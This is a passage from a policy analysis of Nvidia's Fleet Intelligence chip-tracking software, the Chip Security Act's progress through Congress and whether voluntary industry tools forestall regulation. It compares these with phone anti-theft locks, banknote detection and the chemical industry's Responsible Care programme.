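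A designer can also turn a reporting tool into one that disables chips by making a chip stop when it cannot prove its location, as *The Closing Window* recommends. But in the earlier example with 50 diverted chips, immediately shutting down every chip that fails to report would stop six honest users' chips for each diverted one. Waiting a week would spare most of the honest users' chips, but it would also let diverted chips run for another week.

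These stoppages would disrupt large training jobs more than the totals suggest, because such jobs spread work over many chips that depend on each other. If each chip had a one in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly losing its permission to run, independently of the others, a job using 10,000 chips would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one stoppage each day. Operators can restart from a saved copy, but they would still have good reason to object.

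Ansari's ratings show the same divide. Software that locates chips by signal delay needs engineering but no fundamental research, while built-in off-switches still need research and development. Ansari also considers remote disabling politically speculative, because many countries would refuse to let a foreign authority hold that power. Policymakers could therefore accept most of Nvidia's case against kill switches and still require location reports.

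### Trust and user control

The H20 inquiry supports Nvidia's claim that talk of tracking can damage trust in its products. It is weaker evidence that leaving controls out protects that trust, because the Chinese regulator suspected the H20 even though, by Nvidia's account, the chip had no tracking or shutdown functions. A foreign buyer cannot easily verify a chipmaker's claim that a proprietary chip lacks such functions.

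Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. A suspicious government could then check more than it can today, but it would still have to trust the rest of the AI chip or rely on the guarantee processor to monitor it.

A control can be open to inspection whether it sits in software or in the chip. Customers can read the code of Nvidia's software agent, but the cloud service that interprets the agent's data is closed. An open hardware design can be easier to inspect than a closed service like that one.

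User control makes Nvidia's maintenance tool acceptable to customers, but it also lets a smuggler switch the tool off. Nvidia resolved this conflict in November 2026 by requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The agent still cannot stop a chip, so the requirement does not contradict Reber's rejection of kill switches. It is harder to reconcile with his emphasis on consent, because a neocloud that refuses may lose its supply of chips.

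Nvidia has also restricted how customers use its products before. In 2021 it introduced limits on cryptocurrency mining, which Petrie's 2024 paper suggests were probably harder to build than a simple licence because they had to distinguish one type of work from another. Slowing down mining is much less serious than disabling a data centre, but the example shows that Nvidia does not object to every restriction on how a buyer uses a GPU.

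There is little sign that optional software eased China's distrust. Nvidia repeated its earlier denial when it announced the opt-in service in December 2025, but regulators who had doubted it had no new reason to believe it.

A year later, one Chinese technology site did distinguish the tool from a backdoor. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) says that Fleet Intelligence should not be understood as a GPS device built into the GPU or as a remote shutdown system. But this was a news report, so it is little evidence of the regulator's opinion.

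The new requirement could deepen the distrust. The regulator's 2025 statement cited American demands for tracking, and Nvidia now presents its tool as a way to verify product locations for BIS audits. Taken literally, "non-US Neocloud providers" includes a Chinese neocloud that has lawfully bought H200s. Nvidia has not said whether it would exempt China, where sending such data abroad to help a US regulator could cause difficulties.

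### The silicon that the software needs

Fleet Intelligence is only partly a software tool, because its attestation relies on a key already held in the chip. Without that key, the agent could only pass on the data it received from the server.

However, a key in the chip is not enough. Fleet Intelligence does not attest Hopper chips, even though the H100, a Hopper chip, has keys fused into it at the factory and can attest for confidential computing. Nvidia may therefore be able to extend the check to Hopper through software or firmware, but its announcement does not say why it left Hopper out.

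On-chip controls also need outside software. In Petrie's off-switch, each security block generates a random number, and software has to collect these numbers, send them to the authority and bring back the licences. An operator could delete that software as easily as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent, but the chip would stop when its allowance ran out. Without the Fleet Intelligence agent, the chip keeps running and Nvidia sees only that the reports have ended.

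A later mandate might not have to wait for new chips. A regulator could require different software that used the same keys, perhaps with a verifier that Nvidia did not run. Uninstalling Nvidia's agent leaves those keys in place.

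## Do voluntary tools forestall regulation?

Fleet Intelligence has not stopped Congress from moving towards a mandate. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026, a year after Nvidia first described the software, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. It is harder to tell whether the tool slowed the Act, weakened its text or helped it advance. Most of the concessions to industry were already in a draft from July 2025, five months before the tool became public, and a scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 gave Congress another reason to act.

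### Forestalling and legal pre-emption

When one law pre-empts another, courts stop applying the overridden law. A company's voluntary measure does not have that effect. If the Chip Security Act passes, Nvidia will not be able to avoid it by arguing in court that Fleet Intelligence already deals with smuggling.

Voluntary tools can forestall regulation only by persuasion, before a law is passed. Congress keeps all its powers, but its members may decide that a law is no longer worth the effort. Economists often call this "preemption", which also has a separate legal meaning, so readers should check which sense a paper on voluntary regulation uses.

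The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled forestalling in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a paper on industrial pollution. In their model, consumers who want less pollution can press for regulation, but organising themselves is costly. Firms know this and can clean up somewhat in advance. If they do enough, what consumers would still gain from regulation no longer covers the cost of fighting for it. In simple form, supporters pursue a mandate when:

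value of the mandate − value of the voluntary measure > political cost of passing the mandate

Passing a mandate takes staff time, leaves its supporters owing favours to colleagues, and means a fight with industry. Suppose supporters value a tracking mandate at 100 and put the burden of passing it at 50. With no voluntary tool, they gain 50 and go ahead. If chipmakers then offer a tool worth 60, the mandate adds only 40, less than the burden of passing it, so supporters drop it. Any tool worth more than 50 would have been enough, even if it was worse than the mandate.

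But a working tool can also show that tracking is feasible, which weakens the industry's main technical objection. If that reduces the political downside of a mandate to 30, the mandate's added benefit of 40 outweighs it and the mandate passes after all. The chipmakers have still gained something, because the supporters' net gain has fallen from 50 to 10 and a small setback could now defeat the bill.

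By the same reasoning, a voluntary tool can lead to a weaker law. A second version of the mandate that accepts software like Nvidia's might be worth 80 to supporters and take 35 in effort to pass. Without a voluntary tool, supporters choose the full mandate because it gains them 50, compared with 45 for the weaker version. With a tool worth 60 already available, the full mandate adds only 40, which doesn't justify the effort of 50. If the tool also reduces the effort of passing the weaker version to 15, because companies can hardly object to software they already offer, that version adds 20 for an effort of 15 and passes.

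If a chipmaker tells Congress that its software catches smugglers, a mandate looks less necessary, but the company will also find it harder to argue that a mandate is unworkable.

Nobody has measured these quantities for the Chip Security Act. The numbers show only the direction of each effect, and evidence for either effect has to come from the Act's history and text.

### The Act's route through Congress

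The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later with three other Republicans and four Democrats, including Bill Foster of Illinois. By 15 July there was a marked-up replacement for the House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). ("ANS" is short for an amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces a bill's whole text.)

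Huizenga then tried to attach the Act to that year's defence bill through an amendment dated 29 August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one is very likely to become law. The attempt failed, and the Act was still a standalone bill at the start of 2026.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, a release from Huizenga's office. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security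 Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the committee's version would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. Public spending was therefore unlikely to be a serious obstacle, though the estimate leaves out what chipmakers and their customers would have to spend.

At the end of June, Huizenga offered new wording for the House's 2027 defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two related measures. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

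Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to approve. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported on 3 December that he had signalled support for the first time. Nvidia had announced its requirement for neoclouds three days earlier, and Jensen Huang was about to testify before Scott's committee.

As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final defence bill, so none of the three measures had appeared in a final text. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that the text could be released within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it. A late change is possible, since lobbying by Nvidia, with White House backing, helped remove a different chip measure from the defence bill in 2025.

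### The two bills alongside it

Neither of the other two bills would make a chip report its location.

The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with chip sales. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Faisal reports that it would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling chips as capable as Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it includes language on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centres.

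The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give their governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have already softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission instead.

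Combining the three measures makes it harder for a voluntary tool to forestall regulation. A tracking tool can substitute for a tracking mandate, but not for a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, so a senator who mainly wants the ban has no reason to give up the package because Nvidia's customers now run monitoring software. Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three measures, said of the tracking requirement that every chip leaving the country "should be tagged".

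### What the Act accepts as a security mechanism

The June 2026 amendment is the most detailed version of the Act discussed here, though negotiators may have changed its wording since. It gives four examples of what would count as a chip security mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, made by an American company, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce considers reliable
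- location checks in which a trusted landmark server pings the chip, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

In the second example, the bill's "attestations" are a company's own statements about its stock of chips, not messages signed by a chip. This option mainly suits American cloud companies with data centres abroad, because the company would have to satisfy Commerce that it keeps secure control of the chips until it disposes of them.

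The Secretary of Commerce would choose among the mechanisms after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The choice could differ by region and company, so Commerce could require pings from a neocloud in Malaysia but accept written statements from an American company's data centre in Norway. Rehman points out that one mechanism would be enough, so Commerce could satisfy the Act with inspections and no tracking technology. Rehman also criticises the word "periodic", because a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace the evidence. Inspections would need to be random or at very short notice.

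Fleet Intelligence would not clearly qualify by itself. Its published functions do not include a ping from a landmark server, and Nvidia does not control the servers of a neocloud in Malaysia, so it could not easily vouch for them under the second example. Commerce could approve the software under the last example, but coordinates that customers enter themselves are unlikely to provide "significant confidence". Nvidia's site visits might count as audits, so its whole compliance programme has a better chance of qualifying than the software alone.

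The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. The dates below assume that this happens on 31 December 2026.

| Latest date | Time allowed | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2027 | 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 27 September 2027 | 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 31 December 2027 | 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
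| 31 December 2028 | 2 years | Report on whether chips need stronger mechanisms |
| 31 December 2030 | 2 years after that assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

Commerce could move faster. It could also waive the requirements, but only if it decided that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. To issue a waiver, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

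The amendment also says that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which limits what a chip does outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not ban Commerce from requiring these measures, and the same clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact.

### How the text changed

The original House text of May 2025 was shorter and stricter.

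| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Location verification, with audits and company certifications accepted | A mechanism for checking whether anyone has illegally diverted them |
| Deadline | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Reports to BIS of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require reports of failed checks and tampering |
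| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It must require them | It may require them |
| Disabling smuggled chips | Commerce must study ways to change how they function | No instruction to require a kill switch | No instruction to require a kill switch |
| Waiver | None | 7 days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

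The biggest concessions came in the first two months. The July 2025 draft doubled the main deadline, let audits replace electronic checks, and stated that the Act did not require kill switches or hardware-based location checks. It also appears to remove the original instruction to study workload verification (checking what a chip is computing). The June 2026 amendment doesn't contain that instruction either.

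Later versions of the text gave Commerce more discretion. The committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, changed "shall" to "may" for stronger mechanisms. It still called for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule that included a duty to report failures. By June, the checks only had to be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and the duty to report failures was also optional.

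The June amendment also included a change that did not favour the chipmakers. In 2025, Commerce could demand information for its records of chip locations and users only from companies that had received an export licence or other authorisation. The amendment would let it demand this information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing an exported chip, including the server makers and resellers whose sales Nvidia undercounted in the Megaspeed case. Commerce would still not have to keep these records, which Rehman considers a mistake because they would help current enforcement and could later help to verify a treaty.

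### What the industry said in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It wrote that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as MIT Technology Review later reported.

Foster gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that the company never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) both summarise the article.

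The claim therefore rests on one person's memory of conversations. Foster is also one of the Act's original sponsors, so he has an interest in showing that it is workable. He gives no date for the conversations, and his account doesn't establish whether Nvidia meant pings from landmark servers, the customer-installed software or some simpler check.

Even so, the account is plausible, given the private demonstration that Reuters reported and the H100 prototype. An Nvidia engineer who said in a meeting that location checks were possible would have been repeating what others had already shown.

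The trade group's letter and Foster's account could both be accurate. The association represents many companies, and what Nvidia can do on Blackwell may be much harder for a member whose chips have no built-in signing key. "Untested" was also a fair description, because nobody had published a test of signed, timed replies from AI chips at known sites. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend if it refers to the whole Act, since counting chips in a warehouse could satisfy the committee's version. But the association may have been responding to the stricter original text, which was formally still before the committee until 26 March.

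The trade group's public position helped Nvidia in either case. If members of Congress believed that tracking might not work, a mandate would remain politically difficult to pass. Nvidia also did not have to make that argument under its own name.

### Did the tool delay a mandate?

The sequence of events gives little support to the idea that the tool forestalled regulation. The Act did not leave committee in the seven months before the tool became public. Within a year of the tool's appearance, the Act had passed the committee unanimously and been added to the Senate's defence bill, and leaders in both chambers had agreed to it.

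Fleet Intelligence is also unlikely to have caused the Act's failure in 2025, because Reuters published its story on 10 December, when Congress had almost finished that year's defence bill. Nvidia could have shown lawmakers the software privately before then, but there is no public evidence that it did so to keep the Act out of the bill.

Nvidia's voluntary tools may still have delayed the Act, which might have moved even faster if the company had offered nothing. Scott held back his support until December 2026, and a voluntary tool may have been one reason, though the reports of his endorsement do not explain the wait. Nvidia's strongest voluntary step, the requirement announced on 30 November, did not prevent Scott, the last holdout, from agreeing to a mandate three days later.

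### Did it soften the text?

The most important changes came too early to be a response to the Chinese regulator's summons of Nvidia over the H20 or to Nvidia's public statement against kill switches. The one-year deadline, the acceptance of audits and the kill-switch clause were all in the draft of 15 July 2025, about two weeks before the summons, which itself came before the statement.

The tool could have influenced the 2026 changes. By then, members of Congress could see that a chipmaker was offering its own monitoring, and some may have felt safer giving Commerce discretion over stronger mechanisms and reporting. But ordinary lobbying explains the changes equally well. The trade group was opposing the bill in the same month that the committee revised it. Rehman attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, but states this as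 an assumption.

A sponsor could also have agreed to a longer deadline without any pressure from Nvidia. Agencies often need time to consult companies and write rules, and 180 days is short for a requirement covering every advanced chip that the United States exports. A sponsor might have accepted the delay to help the Act survive a court challenge or a hostile Commerce Department.

### Did it show that a mandate was workable?

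This explanation fits events best, although the evidence is thin. Nvidia described software that could indicate a chip's country, the committee approved the Act less than four months later, and a sponsor says Nvidia conceded in private that it could comply. Members who had been unsure about the technology may well have found the mandate easier to support.

However, the Act's sponsors had already said in May 2025 that the technology existed, so they did not need Fleet Intelligence as proof. The unanimous vote is also weak evidence about feasibility, because the committee's text accepted inspections. A member who thought pings would never work could still vote for it.

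Events outside the model could have had the same effect. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a woman who had run Megaspeed. Nvidia had reinstated him by the end of the month, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) directly links the reported affair to Congress's interest in new restrictions.

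In the earlier example, a tool worth 60 blocked a mandate with a political cost of 50. The scandal could let the mandate pass in two ways. If it weakens supporters' confidence in Nvidia, they may value its tool at only 40, so the mandate now adds 60 and passes with a gain of 10. If it instead makes opposition embarrassing and reduces the political cost to 30, the mandate still adds 40 and again passes with a gain of 10. The gain is also 10 when the tool proves tracking feasible, so an observer who saw only that the mandate passed could not tell which of the three had happened.

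The scandal cannot explain everything either, because the committee voted in March and the Senate took up the package in July, months before Huang resigned. The scandal probably had the most influence on the last stage, when Scott had to decide and Nvidia was poorly placed to object.

### Evidence of Nvidia's intentions

There is good evidence that Nvidia has tried to stop or weaken chip legislation. In 2025, it lobbied to remove the Gain AI Act. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September 2026 that both companies were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the China chip provisions in the 2027 defence bill.

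This lobbying makes it plausible that Nvidia built or released Fleet Intelligence to forestall a mandate, but it doesn't show that the software was part of the campaign. Nvidia has not said publicly that it built or released the software for that reason. Bot Mutiny reports that Foster did not ask Nvidia's representatives why the company wasn't adopting tracking tools voluntarily, so the conversations he describes don't reveal its motive either.

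Nvidia's public statements, if anything, fit poorly with a plan to replace a mandate. A company that wanted Congress to rely on its tool would probably promote it as useful against smuggling. In December 2025, Nvidia would not elaborate to Reuters on whether the software could be used that way. When MIT Technology Review asked the same question in October 2026, Nvidia did not answer directly and said that diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had.

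That reply disputes the value of a mandate. If there is little smuggling, a mandate is worth much less than 100 and may not justify its cost even without a voluntary tool. The argument also suited Nvidia because the company could make it without admitting that tracking was feasible or advertising a tracking product to customers in China. Huang abandoned much of the argument in his Senate testimony on 3 December.

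Nvidia did not openly present Fleet Intelligence as a tool for export compliance until 30 November 2026. By then the Act was close to entering the defence bill, so Nvidia looks more likely to have been trying to influence how a mandate would work, or to limit the damage at two appearances before Congress that week, than to prevent a mandate. But the new BIS rules also gave it a separate reason to want better records from overseas neoclouds. Nvidia may have had several motives at once, and the order of the announcements is not enough to tell them apart.

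Better evidence would include internal messages about the decision to release the tool, notes from Nvidia's meetings with congressional staff, or drafts of the Act that cite Fleet Intelligence as a reason for a change. Lobbying disclosures would help less, because they can show that Nvidia lobbied on a bill but not what it offered in return.

### The choice left to Commerce

If the Act passes in roughly its June form, the argument about voluntary tools will move from Congress to the Commerce Department. Officials would have to decide whether pings from independent landmark servers add enough to Nvidia's existing programme to justify imposing them on the industry. Supporters in Congress faced the same question, but Commerce could choose a weak mechanism and still comply with the law.

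The Act requires Commerce to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already covers 100,000 GPUs, which is strong evidence that software monitoring is feasible, and the company would find it difficult to argue otherwise. But Nvidia could argue that its service was the most that was practical on that date, and that anything more demanding should wait for the later assessment. Commerce would then not have to require stronger checks until the end of 2030, if at all.

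Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would introduce a stricter bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check that the licence was valid before the chip could connect. He also expects the recent events to put companies under strong political pressure to verify where their chips are. His proposal would move from reporting towards the kind of control Nvidia has publicly opposed. If Nvidia shows in the meantime that it can reliably identify and locate its customers' chips, it will have built part of what such a licensing system needs.

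## What happened when other industries offered voluntary measures?

Phone makers, central banks and chemical companies all tried voluntary measures long before chipmakers did. Anti-theft locks probably reduced phone theft, partly because phone owners want them to work. Software that recognises banknotes spread without any general law, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which for years relied on companies to assess themselves, members cut pollution no faster than other firms. The phone locks are the most encouraging case, but they are also the least like chip tracking, because the customer who runs the tracking tool may also be the smuggler.

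### Smartphone locks

In April 2014 CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, announced a voluntary commitment to offer anti-theft locks, which let owners disable stolen phones remotely and stop thieves from resetting them for resale. Companies that signed it promised a free tool for new models made after July 2015. The tool would erase the owner's data, make the phone unusable to anyone else, block reactivation as far as was technically possible, and reverse all this if the owner recovered the phone. Companies could preinstall the tool or leave owners to download it.

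A month later, Minnesota passed the first state law, which required little more than the companies' voluntary commitment. New phones had to come with an anti-theft tool or be able to download one, at no cost to the buyer. The law also required the industry to describe the tool it would use, and the companies' reply, the *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, reproduced their commitment. The similarity doesn't prove that the commitment shaped the law, since a federal bill from February 2014 had already proposed requiring only that the feature be "made available", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*.

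The industry cited its own agreement in opposing state mandates, Land Line (2014) reported, but California State Senator Mark Leno objected that the agreement left owners to turn the lock on. He wanted the lock on by default and said, "Nothing less will solve the problem." His bill became law in August 2014, and Fortune's *Smartphone thieves, meet California's kill switch* (2014) describes it as the first state law to require the lock to be on by default. Owners could still switch it off. Sellers of phones without a lock faced penalties of $500 to $2,500 per violation, according to SC Media's *Calif. passes law requiring smartphone kill switch technology*.

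Like the Chip Security Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) let manufacturers use software, hardware or both. The EFF, a digital rights group, still opposed the bill because technology changes faster than law and it thought writing a specific technical solution into law was risky.

The voluntary commitment therefore did not prevent a mandate in either state, although Minnesota's law required little beyond what the companies had already promised. The companies later strengthened the commitment. The Benton Institute's *CTIA and Participating Wireless Companies Announce New Effort to Help Consumers* says they did so at the request of the Federal Communications Commission's chairman, to encourage more people to use the tools.

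When Apple introduced its lock in September 2013, owners had to turn it on. Apple made the lock the default in September 2014, according to PYMNTS, a few weeks after California's law was signed and ten months before the law took effect. Owners still had to turn on Samsung's equivalent when the industry reported to Minnesota.

### Did the locks reduce theft?

Police figures show that iPhone robberies fell by 40 per cent in San Francisco and 25 per cent in New York after Apple introduced its lock, compared with 27 and 16 per cent for all phones. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015) dates the iPhone figures to the 12 months after September 2013, but *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* gives the same percentages for January 2013 to December 2014, so the period they cover is uncertain.

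A comparison between brands is more informative. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, cites San Francisco police data showing that thefts of Apple phones fell by 38 per cent while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 12 per cent. Phone robberies in the city also fell overall, so although some thieves may have switched brands, that is unlikely to explain the whole drop in Apple thefts.

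If Fortune's dates are right, iPhone thefts fell while the lock was still optional. One likely reason is that a thief in the street cannot tell which iPhones are locked, so owners who turned the lock on also protected those who had not. Optional chip tracking does not have this effect, because a company that diverts its own chips knows which ones are tracked.

The UK Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) estimated the lock's effect in London more carefully, by looking for a change beyond the existing trend. It found 3 to 15 fewer iPhone thefts a day by early January 2014, less than four months after the lock's launch. People in London were reporting almost 100,000 stolen phones a year, and just over half were iPhones, or roughly 140 iPhones a day. The lock therefore reduced iPhone thefts by about 2 to 11 per cent in its first months, much less than the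 American figures suggest.

Phone theft in England and Wales was also falling before the locks existed. HuffPost UK's *Thefts Of Mobile Phones Fall To Lowest Level For A Decade* reports that the number of victims fell 17 per cent, from a peak of 897,000 in 2008/09 to 742,000 in 2012/13. It then dropped to 401,000 by 2016/17, which is consistent with the locks having helped. But London's police had started extra patrols in theft hotspots in February 2013, and the Home Office said it was hard to be definite about what caused the national fall.

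Recent figures from London have the same problem. iPhone theft there fell by 18 per cent in a year, and the police gave some of the credit to sharing data with Apple, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). Apple also turned on a stronger protection by default, which cut reactivations of stolen phones by 60 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026). However, Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* reports that thefts and robberies of all phones fell by 19 per cent between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. The periods do not match exactly, but iPhone theft does not seem to have fallen more than phone theft overall. Police work may explain much of both falls. A two-year police effort halved phone theft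 in one London hotspot, according to Carey's *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (2026).

The locks probably reduced iPhone theft, since the London estimate and the comparison with Samsung both support this, but it is unclear by how much.

### Banknote detection

Central banks began studying the threat from colour copiers and scanners in the early 1990s, according to Currency News. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised a system to stop people from counterfeiting money on personal computers. The system puts a digital watermark in a banknote's artwork. Software or equipment that detects the watermark does not capture or reproduce the image.

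The central banks persuaded manufacturers to build this in, although no general law required it. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed the system, says several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily because of the harm counterfeit money causes. The companies may also have faced other pressure, since the group's undated *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions that a number of countries are considering legislation, preferences in government purchasing, and import restrictions.

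The terms were also easy for manufacturers to accept. The central banks supplied the code free of charge, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), so manufacturers did not have to develop a detector. Adobe, which was not the first software company to use the code, added it to its image-editing program Photoshop in October 2003. Most customers never try to copy a banknote, so manufacturers had little reason to fear losing sales. The detector was built into the product, so nobody had to persuade users to install it.

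The number of manufacturers using the system is not public. In 2004, a US Federal Reserve spokeswoman declined to give a number, citing confidentiality agreements. But the system has lasted. The group now has 36 member central banks and note-printing authorities, according to its page *About CBCDG*, and its agreement with Digimarc, which supplies the watermark, runs to the end of 2029.

Its effect on counterfeiting is even less clear. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that counterfeiting is low overall, but gives no figures from before and after the system was introduced. It also describes the system as one of several layers of protection, so the notes' other security features could explain the low level. A determined counterfeiter could presumably use old software or a program without the detector. The system may still stop casual attempts, which would be worthwhile if many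 people with home printers would otherwise try.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, made the programme a condition of membership, so a company could avoid it only by staying out of the association.

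The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require any specific cut in pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), note that a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing" waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

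King and Lenox tested the programme with factory-level data on toxic emissions, which the government had required companies to report to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They used ten years of this data, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

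Companies with worse records than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly. The slower improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, so they were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large reductions that the programme had not caused.

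The study's explanation was that membership could hide poor performers by making them look like everyone else. It covered only toxic emissions, not the programme's other aims, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier by comparison.

The association later brought in outside auditors and made certification compulsory from 2005, but two studies found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

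The scope of the audits may be part of the reason. Certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but did not limit emissions (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Government rules covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002, according to the same paper, so the programme did not keep regulation away for long.

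The results for accidents before certification were better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Using their main method, they estimated that participation prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. Another method put the benefit at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that implied savings of $180 million a year. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because they gained from following them. An explosion harms a company's own plant and staff, while its neighbours suffer much of the harm from its emissions.

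The trade group, now called the American Chemistry Council, still runs the programme. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, so the fall could again have happened without the programme.

### How the designs compare with chip tracking

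| | Phone locks | Banknote detection | Responsible Care | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Owner had to turn on Apple's lock until 2014 | Built in and always on | Required of trade group members | Customer installs it; required of neoclouds outside the US |
| Sanction | Fines for sellers in California | None under a general law | Expulsion, unused as of 2000 | None announced; Nvidia could withhold chips |
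| Outside checks | Police theft records | None published | None required until 2005, then auditors | None announced; Nvidia checks its own customers |
| Who gains | Phone owner | Central banks and the public | Members, through reputation and fewer accidents | Honest customers, through maintenance data and audit records |
| Who might evade it | Thief | User | Member company | Customer |

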